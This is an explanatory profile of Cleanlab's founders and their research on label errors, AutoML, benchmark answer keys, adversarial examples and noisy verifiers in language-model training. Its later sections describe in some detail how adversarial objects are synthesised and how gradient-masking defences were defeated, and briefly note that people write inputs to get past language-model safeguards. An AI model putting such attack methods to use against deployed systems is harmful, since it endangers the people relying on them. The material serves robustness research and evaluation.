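# Cleanlab's founders Curtis Northcutt, Jonas Mueller and Anish Athalye: their research and their account of reliable AI

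## The founders' earlier careers and the company they built

Curtis Northcutt, Jonas Mueller and Anish Athalye are computer scientists who met as doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded the software company Cleanlab in 2021. Northcutt was chief executive, Mueller chief scientist and Athalye chief technology officer. Cleanlab first sold tools for finding mistakes in datasets, and later added tools that estimate whether a language model's answer is correct, including the Trustworthy Language Model. In January 2026 they sold the company to Handshake, a career network that also supplies AI laboratories with training data made by people. The three now publish from Handshake's research arm, Handshake AI.

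### Labels, training and testing

Suppose a researcher wants a program that can tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. She collects 10,000 photographs and pays people to label each one "dog" or "cat". She uses most of them as a training set, from which a model learns to predict the label of a picture. She keeps the rest as a test set, and the model's quality is usually measured by the share of test photographs it gets right. Both steps assume that the labels are correct. If someone has labeled a terrier "cat", the model learns something false if the picture is in the training set, and is marked wrong for correctly answering "dog" if the picture is in the test set.

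A classifier normally returns a probability for each possible answer, such as 0.93 for "dog" and 0.07 for "cat". These probabilities mean little for a photograph that the model trained on, because a large model can memorise its training set, including the wrong labels. An out-of-sample prediction, made for an example the model has never seen, is far more informative. The standard way to get one for every photograph is to split the photographs into five parts, or folds, train a model on four of them, use it to predict the fifth, and repeat the process for each fold. If a photograph of a terrier is labelled "cat" but the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.97, the label is worth checking. Northcutt's method for finding label errors, confident learning, starts from such disagreements. Mueller's best-known software uses the same rotation through the folds for another purpose.

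### Three doctorates

In *The History, Present, and Future*, a 2022 post on Cleanlab's website, Northcutt describes building the system that detected cheating in MIT and Harvard's online courses between 2013 and 2016. He wanted to train a model to recognise cheats but could not, because the labels recording who had cheated were too unreliable, so he began writing software to check them. By his account, the project ended with thousands of users banned and hundreds of thousands of certificates validated. He then applied the idea in a series of research jobs, working on comment rankings at Facebook in 2016, missed wake words on Amazon's Alexa devices in 2017, and training data for the "Hey Google" models in 2019. The details of all this work come from what the founders and their company have published.

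Northcutt's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Confident Learning for Machines and Humans* (2021), presented the method and its software. He wrote it under the physicist Isaac Chuang, a pioneer of quantum computing who later advised the company. Northcutt traces the theory to Chuang's field. In a quantum computer, noise flips bits of information at certain rates. Label errors can be treated in the same way, as if the true labels had passed through a noisy channel that changed some "dog" labels to "cat". Anyone who can estimate the rates of these changes can begin to work backwards to the clean data.

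Mueller finished three years earlier. His thesis, *Flexible models for understanding and optimizing complex populations* (2018), was supervised by Tommi Jaakkola and David Gifford. It is in statistical machine learning, and most of its applications are in gene expression across large populations of cells. One part develops readable ways to describe how two populations differ, and another covers how to intervene on a population cautiously when data are scarce. He then went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. His own page lists him as a senior scientist there. The dates usually given, 2018 to 2022, come from a third-party directory, The Org's *Jonas Mueller*, though Cleanlab's *The Team* also lists him there for four years. Cleanlab's "About" page credits him with building Amazon's service for automated machine learning. The main paper on the service supports shared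 credit, since it has seven authors and Mueller is one of two equal first authors.

Athalye completed his doctorate in computer systems while running Cleanlab's technology. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, still listed him as a doctoral student in June 2023, and he submitted his thesis on 21 August 2024. It is about hardware security modules, small devices that guard secret keys and use them for jobs such as signing certificates. Such a device can work correctly and still leak its secrets, because the time it takes to answer may depend on the key. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) presents a way to prove mathematically that a device reveals nothing beyond what a short specification allows, down to the signals on its wires in each clock cycle. The proof for one certificate-signing device covers 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware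 description, against a 40-line specification.

In an interview with Cerebral Valley, a newsletter about AI start-ups, Mueller said that all three founders had doctorates in machine learning, but thesis records show that Athalye's was in a different field. As a student, Athalye did do influential machine-learning research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. But he trained in a field where researchers ordinarily support a claim of reliability with a proof or an exhaustive test. His blog shows a similar interest in reliability, with posts on testing distributed systems for consistency and designing fairer judging for student competitions.

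### AutoGluon-Tabular

At Amazon, Mueller worked on automated machine learning (AutoML) software, which builds a model from a raw dataset without expert help. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for tables in which one column holds the label to predict. Most AutoML programs of the time searched many model types and settings for the best single model, and some then combined the models they found. AutoGluon skips most of this search and uses its computing time to combine models from a short list of types with sensible default settings.

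AutoGluon first detects whether each column holds numbers, categories, text or dates and converts it into a form the models can use. It then trains six types of model, including neural networks, random forests and two kinds of boosted decision trees. Boosted trees add up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Every model type goes through the rotation described above, with one copy trained for each held-out fold, so every row gets an out-of-sample prediction from every type. If time allows, AutoGluon reshuffles the rows into new folds, repeats the process and averages the results.

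AutoGluon then builds a second layer by adding the averaged predictions to the original table as extra columns and training the same model types again on the wider table. A second-layer model can learn, for instance, that the random forest is reliable for one kind of row and the neural network for another. This works only because the added columns hold out-of-sample predictions. If the first-layer models had predicted rows they had already memorised, the second layer would learn to rely on whichever of them memorised best. Finally, AutoGluon takes a weighted average of the second layer's outputs, with weights chosen for accuracy. Each layer, model type, fold and repeat multiplies the number of models to train, so two layers, six model types, five folds and three repeats require 2 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 180 models.

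Erickson and colleagues compared AutoGluon with five rivals, including Google's commercial service, on two collections of problems. The first was 39 datasets that other researchers had assembled for testing AutoML, each split into training and test data in ten different ways. After four hours of training, AutoGluon gave the best predictions on 23 of them. The second was 11 past or current competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions. The researchers had no access to the test labels, so they sent their predictions to Kaggle's server for scoring. AutoGluon came first among the six programs in seven of the competitions.

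AutoGluon drew attention for beating 99% of the human teams in two Kaggle competitions after four hours of training, placing 42nd of 3,505 in one and 39th of 2,920 in the other. Over the seven competitions that all six programs completed, though, it beat 70% of teams on average, compared with 63% for Google's service. The authors chose the Kaggle problems themselves, so the 39 outside datasets are stronger evidence, and the results on the two sets agree. An experiment that removed one component after another also supports the design, since dropping the second layer raised the average error most.

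Five years later, AutoGluon was still the standard for comparison. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard based on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053, and used AutoGluon 1.3 as the reference for what a practitioner could easily achieve. By then AutoGluon had a competitor in tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a great many artificial tables. Such a model takes in an entire new table and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, with no further training. A tuned version of one, TabPFNv2, beat AutoGluon on the 33 datasets small enough for it. Developers of both systems helped design the benchmark. Three of the paper's seven authors develop AutoGluon and two helped create TabPFNv2, including one person who did both.

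In 2026 the foundation models also pulled ahead of AutoGluon on larger tables. The results were still close in February, when *TabICLv2* (2026) compared the model of that name with AutoGluon 1.5 on 51 datasets. AutoGluon had the better average rank, 3.88 against 4.82, but lost 57% of the head-to-head comparisons. In May, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that an enhanced version of its model led AutoGluon 1.5 by more than 100 points on TabArena's Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, in about a tenth of the running time. By September, Prior Labs reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) a lead of 130 points over the newer AutoGluon 1.6, equivalent to winning about 68% of comparisons. *TabFM-Auto* (2026), in which AI coding agents design the processing steps around a foundation model, ranks AutoGluon 1.5 ninth on classification and tenth on predicting quantities.

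All four of those comparisons come from the makers of rival systems, but they point the same way, and AutoGluon's own developers have acted on the same view. According to AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* release notes, the recommended setting now relies mainly on three foundation models, with boosted trees alongside, and wins 67% of comparisons with version 1.5 while training 27 times faster. Another setting, for non-commercial use, adds TabPFN-3, but the 130-point gap was not measured against that setting. AutoGluon has thus lost its lead to single models and kept up by combining them. In *TabArena*, a simulated mixture of every model on the leaderboard also did better than any one of them. Mueller's part in this ended when he left Amazon, and Erickson and others developed the recent versions.

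### From a software package to a sale

Mueller told Cerebral Valley that Amazon's AutoML tools, such as AutoGluon, let programmers without special training build good models on benchmark and tutorial datasets. The same programmers got little value from the tools at work, he said, because their data were full of faults they could not diagnose. He thought AutoML would need a companion, "something that tells you everything wrong with your data". Cleanlab's commercial product followed that plan by automatically fitting models to a customer's dataset, as AutoGluon does, and then using their predictions to flag the entries most likely to be wrong. The founders called this approach data-centric AI, meaning that they improved a model by improving its data, with the model held fixed.

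The company grew out of a free software package, cleanlab, whose beginnings the founders describe differently. Northcutt writes that he released the first version in 2017, after researchers at a conference doubted that a few lines of code could find label errors in any kind of data. Cerebral Valley's introduction to its interview with Mueller dates the project to 2018 and credits all three founders, and Mueller speaks of what "we" published and released. The publication record suggests that Northcutt began it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out the method in *Confident Learning*, without Mueller or Athalye, and the only paper by all three founders on Mueller's older publication list dates from 2021. The year is harder to settle, since 2017 rests on Northcutt's recollection and 2018 on a journalist's introduction.

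Mueller says the founders decided to start a company at the end of 2021, when large firms that used the package had begun asking for support. In October 2023 Cleanlab announced a $25 million funding round led by Menlo Ventures and TQ Ventures. The company puts its funding at $30 million, which may include earlier money, since Bain Capital Ventures had already invested before that round. Cleanlab had 29 employees when Mueller gave the interview, and he hoped to reach 40.

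It is difficult to establish from outside how widely companies used the software. In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) claims more than a million downloads and use by "100+ of Fortune-100 companies", although the Fortune 100 contains only 100 companies. A note beneath the letter gives the figure as over 100 of the Fortune 500, which is much more plausible. Cleanlab's "About" page advertises over 20,000 citations for the founders, but the three individual totals listed below add up to about 12,500. The page may mix old and new figures, but such numbers are best treated as advertising.

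The letter announced the sale to Handshake on 28 January 2026. The parties did not disclose the price, according to Datasite's deal database (2026). Northcutt explained that other companies selling training data had been recruiting their experts through Handshake's network of 20 million people. Handshake had entered that business itself, he said, but lacked a research group that could work with the AI laboratories. Cleanlab would become that group, with a "singular focus" on the data that train the most advanced models. Northcutt promised users of the free package that it would stay open-source, under a more permissive licence. He made no comparable promise to the companies that paid for Cleanlab's products, but told them that the founders would now tackle unreliable AI "upstream", in the data that models learn from.

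## Label errors and how confident learning finds them

A label error is a label that differs from the true answer, such as "cat" on a photograph of a terrier. When a model's prediction differs from the label, the label may be wrong, but the model may also be wrong, as happens with unusual pictures, or the example may be ambiguous. A photograph of a dog beside a cat has two defensible labels, and a bad drawing may have none. A program can't distinguish these three cases because it has only the label and the model's prediction.

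Confident learning assumes that label noise is class-conditional, an idea Northcutt and colleagues take from work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. This means that the chance of an example receiving a particular wrong label depends only on its true class. People may label a leopard "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but under this assumption they mislabel a leopard half hidden in grass no more often than one in plain view. This simplification makes the problem manageable because a single table can then describe all the noise in a dataset, with an entry for each pair of classes that gives the rate at which examples of one receive the label of the other.

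This table describes the noisy channel in Northcutt's comparison with quantum computing. An engineer can measure a channel by sending known symbols through it, but a dataset's owner has no record of the true labels and must estimate the table from a model's predictions. Northcutt took the idea from this comparison, but the method uses no quantum mechanics because the table's entries are ordinary probabilities.

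### The algorithm

Confident learning needs only the given labels and a model's out-of-sample predictions. Any classifier that produces probabilities will do.

The method first sets a threshold t_j for each class j, equal to the average probability of j that the model gives to the examples labelled j. Thresholds differ because models are more confident about some classes than others. For example, the threshold might be 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat".

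The method then sorts the examples into a grid called the confident joint, with a row for each given label and a column for each presumed true class. An example labelled i goes into column j if its probability for j is at least the threshold t_j. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, it goes into the column of the most probable one. If it reaches none, the method leaves it out.

In one example, the model gives an image labelled "dog" a probability of 0.35 for dog and 0.65 for cat. The image reaches the cat threshold but not the dog threshold, so the method counts it as a cat mislabelled as a dog. In another, the model gives an image labelled "cat" 0.55 for dog and 0.45 for cat. Confident learning leaves this image out of the grid and does not count it as an error, because 0.55 is well below what the model usually gives to dogs and 0.45 is below what it gives to cats. A simpler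 method that picked the more likely class would flag the image as a dog mislabelled as a cat.

Because the counts leave out some examples, each row adds up to less than the number of examples with that label. The next step, calibration, scales each row up to that number. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 images with each label.

| Given label | Counted as dog | Counted as cat | Left out | Dogs after scaling | Cats after scaling |
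|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 720 | 80 | 200 | 900 | 100 |
| "Cat" | 30 | 570 | 400 | 50 | 950 |

Dividing the scaled counts by 2,000 gives the estimated share of the dataset in each cell. Here 150 labels, or 7.5%, are wrong. The flipping rates come from the columns. For example, of an estimated 1,050 true cats, 100 are labeled "dog", a rate of 9.5%.

The next step is to prune the data. The default version removes the 110 images in the grid's off-diagonal cells. Other versions use the scaled counts instead. One removes the 100 images labelled "dog" for which the probability of cat most exceeds that of dog, and the 50 images labelled "cat" for which the probability of dog most exceeds that of cat. The user then trains a new model on the remaining images, giving extra weight to classes that lost examples. In this case the weight for dogs would be 950/900, or about 1.06.

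### The proof and the first experiments

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the grid contains every label error and no false alarms if four conditions hold. The noise must be class-conditional, each label must be more common among examples of its own class than among examples of any other, and no example may reach the thresholds of two classes. The fourth condition limits the model's errors. An ideal model's probabilities equal the flipping rates, so it would give every cat in the example above a 9.5% chance of the label "dog". A real model's probabilities can be wrong for every example, as long as none of the model's errors moves a probability across a threshold. If the ideal probability is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, the model's estimate can be up to 0.1 too low without changing the result. Overconfidence about a whole class doesn't change the result either, because it raises the threshold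 by the same amount.

The theorem shows why thresholds help, but users can't check whether a model meets the theorem's condition on a real dataset without knowing the true labels. They therefore can't use the theorem to confirm that they have found all the errors in a particular dataset.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, after corrupting the training labels themselves so that they knew which were wrong. With 20% of the labels wrong and the errors concentrated in a few pairs of classes, the default version found 88% of the wrong labels, and 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. A model trained on the pruned data scored 91.3% on the clean test set, compared with 78.2% for one trained on the noisy labels. With 40% of the labels wrong, the scores were 86.9% and 57.3%, and the best of seven rival methods reached 73.6%. With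 70% wrong, no method exceeded 42%.

Much of this gain came from discarding every example whose label was not the model's most likely class. That simpler method scored 89.9% and 84.2% in the first two of those tests, so the thresholds added between one and three points. The researchers also generated the noise from a class-conditional table, so the experiment did not test the method on noise that violates the class-conditional assumption.

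ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, contains naturally occurring errors but has no true labels to check them against. The largest count off the grid's diagonal was 645 images labelled "projectile" that appeared to be missiles. A missile is a projectile, so the fault is in the list of classes. The grid also showed that the list includes the class "maillot" twice. People who examined 500 flagged images found a problem of some kind in 58% of them, including overlapping classes and pictures with several correct labels. Removing flagged images slightly improved the accuracy of retrained models, even when it shrank the training set by about 10%.

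In 2022 Northcutt wrote that he and Chuang had "invented a new field" to find label errors. Northcutt and colleagues make a smaller and more accurate claim in the paper. They write that numerous studies had developed the principles of pruning, counting and ranking independently, and that "here, we combine them". They credit earlier researchers with counting methods for two classes and with the use of thresholds. They added a direct estimate of the whole grid for any number of classes, provided the proof, and found errors in datasets that most researchers presumed clean.

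### The audit of ten test sets

The three founders first published together on errors in test sets, where a wrong label distorts the results of every model tested. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten of the most-cited public datasets (six image, three text and one audio). They used confident learning to choose suspicious examples, then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge them.

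Five workers saw each flagged example next to clear examples of two classes, the one given by the label and the one the model predicted. They said whether it showed the first, the second, both or neither. The founders counted a label as an error when fewer than three of the five workers confirmed it. For the two largest datasets, workers checked only a random sample of the flagged examples. The review cost $1,623 in total.

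On average, workers upheld 51% of the flags. False alarms included a photo of a runway taken from inside a cockpit, correctly labelled "airplane". Error rates averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles by players of an online game. For ImageNet, workers confirmed 2,916 errors in 50,000 images, or 5.83%.

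These figures include ambiguous examples as well as strict label errors. A majority of workers preferred the model's class for 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet images and rejected both classes for another 293. The label is wrong in both of these groups, which together make up 3.4% of the test set. For the rest, workers either saw both classes or could not agree.

The figures also omit errors that confident learning never flagged. Experts who spent about a minute on each image found problems in 41% of a sample of flagged ImageNet images and in 16% of a sample of unflagged ones. Flagging therefore helps reviewers choose which images to check when they can't check them all. Because almost 90% of the images were unflagged, the founders estimate that ImageNet's true error rate is closer to 20%. However, more than half of the problems in unflagged images were pictures that showed both classes.

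The founders scored 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting the labels, and the ranking was largely unchanged, even though the paper's title says that label errors "destabilize" benchmarks. The order did change when they scored the models only on the 1,428 images that had a clear corrected label. On those images, NASNet-large, a high-capacity model, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The founders suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the annotators' systematic mistakes.

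They then worked out how common such images would have to be to change the overall ranking. The 1,428 images made up 2.9% of the test set after the founders excluded images with no agreed label. The founders raised that share by randomly removing correctly labelled images. At about 9%, with roughly 70% of the correctly labelled images removed, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. The ranking would therefore reverse on a test set about three times as noisy as ImageNet's, with the same kind of errors. A developer with only the uncorrected labels would not notice the reversal, because the larger model would still score higher on those labels.

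Even this narrower finding is open to doubt. The 1,428 images are an unusual sample of errors, because for each one a ResNet-50 predicted a different label from the given one and the workers chose the model's prediction. Other models that make similar predictions would have an advantage on these images. Two copies of ResNet-50 from different software libraries ranked 2nd and 28th on them, so size alone cannot explain the ranking. The founders report a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, but it depends on 18 images.

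### Independent tests

People mislabel blurred, cropped and unusual pictures more often than clear ones, which breaks the class-conditional assumption. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares confident learning with other detectors. It leaves tests of artificial noise that varies with the example to later work, but four of its tests use real labelling mistakes, which are the nearest available substitute. Each detector had to flag as many examples as there were wrong labels. The table gives the share of wrong labels that each detector missed, so lower is better.

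| Dataset (share of labels wrong) | Confident learning, default | Confident learning, likeliest class | Averaging over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, milder version (9.0%) | 52.5% | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisier version (40.2%) | 27.8% | 16.9% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M (38.3%) | 41.6% | 33.1% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N (18.5%) | 66.3% | 44.5% | 35.1% |

The method in the last column averages a model's probabilities over every pass through the training data, then compares the average for the given label with the highest average among the other labels. A network tends to learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, so the average still reflects the early passes, when its predictions differed from those labels. The method also needs only one training run, while confident learning usually needs several. Pickler and colleagues proposed this combination themselves, so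 they had an interest in its success.

The fixed quota put the default version at a disadvantage because that version tends to flag fewer examples. When Pickler and colleagues removed the quota and had the averaging method flag as many examples as the default version did, the gap shrank to two points on Clothing1M. It was still ten points on the milder CIFAR-10N and 28 on Food-101N.

A broken assumption cannot be the whole explanation, because the default version also missed 23% to 24% of the errors on CIFAR-10 with 20% artificial noise that followed the class-conditional rule. Averaging missed 6% to 7%.

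*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports a more favourable result from testing confident learning on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures with a more modern network. The scores ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one at least 96.7% of the time, including on sets of labels with human mistakes. These scores were the model's probabilities for the existing labels, without any thresholds. The likeliest-class version in the table ranks its flags by the same probability, and it beat the default on all four datasets. Together the two studies suggest that out-of-sample predictions rank suspicious labels well and that the default thresholds discard some of that information. A user with time to check a fixed number of labels would probably do better to start at the top of the ranking.

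Methods of this kind cannot find many label errors when the model has learned the errors too. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, with a rate of 31.3% in the "letter" category. The best published model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels, so it must be reproducing most of the errors, and a detector that looks for disagreement would find few of them. The model may reproduce them partly because 35% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

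### Wrong answer keys in language-model benchmarks

A language model benchmark is usually a list of questions, and the labels are the official answers. Confident learning requires a fixed set of classes, which open-ended questions lack, so auditors use experts or other models to check the answers.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to review 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by academic experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 98 on every attempt. The physicists blamed the question or its official answer in 86 cases, the grading in four and the model in eight. At least 43% of the 202 physics questions were therefore defective. Some had wrong answers, and others were ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption. The model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% when the researchers removed these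 questions. But removing questions that a model has failed raises its score whatever the reason for the failure, so the count of 86 is better evidence of defects in the benchmark.

Faulty answer keys do not necessarily change which model ranks first. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical questions, most of which had divided the leading models or been missed by every model. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answers, still rejected 125 of them. Removing those questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points. The models' order stayed the same, except that two previously tied DeepSeek models moved a third of a point apart.

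## Adversarial examples and tests that mislead

A test set can make a model look better than it is even when every label is correct, because it tests the model only on ordinary inputs. As a student, Athalye studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that a person may not notice the alteration.

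An attacker can create an adversarial example by altering a photograph of a dog so that a model calls it a cat. The label "dog" is still right, unlike in a label error, where the recorded answer is wrong. The attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each pixel's value so that the effects on the model add up. Random changes to thousands of pixels would mostly cancel each other out.

The attacker usually finds these directions with the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower the probability of a particular answer. A typical attack computes the gradient, changes every pixel slightly, and repeats this hundreds of times while keeping the total change below a set limit. Computing the gradient directly requires full access to the model, which researchers call the white-box setting.

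### Objects that fool a classifier from many angles

In 2017 it was unclear whether such attacks mattered outside the laboratory. Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that they posed little danger to self-driving cars, because the cars' cameras see each object from many distances and angles, and an alteration that works in one view tends to fail in the next. A week later, OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are this fragile. A classifier labeled an altered picture of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% undid the effect. The same post also presented altered images that kept fooling the classifier across a range of scales and angles.

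Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, describe a general way to make them, called expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack optimises the alteration for a single view. This one optimises its average effect over many views, by searching for the altered pattern x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original pattern, y is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and t is a randomly chosen view, with its own angle, distance and lighting. E is the average over all such views. The first term is the average log-probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. The second is the average visible difference d between the altered and original patterns, measured on a colour scale that roughly matches human perception. λ sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes.

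For a solid object, the pattern is the colouring of its surface. At each step, the program renders the object in 40 views, calculates how each point of the surface affects the model's answer in each view, and changes the colours in the direction that helps most on average. To prepare for real-world conditions, the researchers also varied the camera noise and the colours, since 3D printers reproduce colours inaccurately.

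They first tested the method in simulation on ten objects, with 20 randomly chosen wrong answers for each. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer in 83.4% of views, although the rate was much lower for some of the 200 combinations. They then printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each.

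| Printed object | Chosen wrong answer | Another wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (as "rifle") | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball (as "espresso") | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of its other wrong answers were similar to the target label, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

These results refute the idea that a change of viewpoint is enough to protect a classifier, since one counterexample can do that. They are weaker evidence of danger to real systems. Athalye and colleagues wrote that they had shown "conclusively" that adversarial examples are a practical concern, but they had printed only two objects and had full access to the one classifier they attacked. They also wrote in a caption that the turtle was classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", but the count was 82 in 100.

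A self-driving car also needs a detector, which finds the objects in a scene before naming them and is harder to fool than a classifier. Three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, soon fooled two standard detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), including with physical objects, though they needed large alterations. Another team put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. According to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), a road-sign classifier then gave the wrong answer the team had chosen in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

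### Defences that only stopped the attack

Meanwhile, researchers were proposing defences for classifiers. They usually judged a defence by running known attacks against it, and if the attacks failed, they concluded that the model was robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that this conclusion often did not follow. An attack that relies on the gradient will fail if the gradient is missing, random or numerically unstable, even if the model still has adversarial examples. Athalye and his colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients and described three kinds, with a way around each.

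Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step whose output changes in jumps. A defence called thermometer encoding replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attack has no gradient to follow. The attacker can get around this by running the defence unchanged when computing the model's answer, but substituting a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. If the defence only cleans up a picture, its output is close to its input, and the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step were not there. The approximation makes each step of the attack slightly wrong, but the attack still succeeds over many steps.

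Some defences act at random, for example by resizing each picture by an unpredictable amount. This produces stochastic gradients, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next run. The attacker can use expectation over transformation, which averages over the defence's random choices as the earlier attack averaged over views of the turtle.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence puts the picture through a long, repetitive computation before classifying it. The gradient passes back through every stage and can shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use. Some of these defences replace the input with a similar picture from a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic pictures. An attacker can avoid the long computation by searching only among pictures the generative model can produce, because the defence should in principle leave those unchanged.

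Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with full access.
- An attack that may change the picture without limit still fails sometimes, although it could replace the picture entirely.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
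- Allowing larger alterations does not make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Its designers had combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples. The combined model classified 80% of pictures correctly under their own full-access attack, but only 67% when they used adversarial examples made for a different model.

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access, but none of the papers included a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the original papers' limits on alterations.

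| Defence | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns brightness into ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance from similar ones | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | Stochastic | 0% |
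| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards a more typical one | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a generated one | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made for an earlier model | None | 15% |

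The defences were tested on different datasets and under different limits, so their percentages can't be used to rank them. Defense-GAN's 55% is for handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than the colour photographs used to test adversarial training. The fall from each defence's originally claimed accuracy is more informative. Accuracy dropped from over 60% to zero for the strongest input transformations and from 46% to 9% for PixelDefend. The designers of random resizing had reported 32.8% and dismissed a stronger attack, which would account for many more of the random choices, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out by sampling a few of the choices at each step, and accuracy fell to zero.

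Adversarial training held up because it does not interfere with the gradient. During training, a strong attack repeatedly searches for the worst alteration within the limit, and the model learns to classify the result correctly. Attacks on the finished model still work properly and succeed about half the time, as the method's designers had reported. They had also checked for all five warning signs. But the method was difficult to apply to a collection as large as ImageNet, and it gave only limited protection against kinds of alteration not used in training.

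It also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Accuracy with both thermometer encoding and adversarial training fell from 80% to 30% under the new attack, lower than with adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the model against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

Two replies from researchers whose defences were tested limit these findings. The team that proposed input transformations suggested that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how it rebuilt each picture. The team behind local intrinsic dimensionality said they had never intended it as a defence, although they had argued that attackers would find it hard to evade. Excluding it would make the count six of eight. The sample also leaves out two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed to resist only attackers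 without full access, so the "seven of nine" figure does not cover the whole field.

Athalye and colleagues recommended that designers state what an attacker knows and may change, and make claims specific enough to test. They also called for adaptive attacks, which the tester builds after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Much of this advice repeated earlier work. Adaptive attacks have since become a standard part of evaluating a defence, but they can't prove that it is robust, because even when a good attack fails, a different one might succeed.

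Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) reviews a decade of attacks and defences and still describes neural networks as vulnerable, which it calls a "huge risk" for automated driving. People also write inputs to get past language models' safeguards, and a safeguard that has resisted every known attempt may still fail against a new one.

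### Training with a check that is sometimes wrong

In 2026 Athalye again studied unreliable checks, this time in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a verifier, which is a program or another model, scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Verifiers make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct formula written in an unexpected form.

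Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much such mistakes matter. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small open language model, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The model wrote 16 answers per problem, and its reward for each was the share of tests passed, with a penalty if the answer contained no code. In the main experiment, the researchers sometimes swapped pass and fail in every test result for all 16 answers to a problem. They decided afresh whether to do this each time a problem came up in training. They scored the model on 90 other problems, using the correct test results, and averaged two checks from late in training.

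| Problems with reversed results | Average score | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
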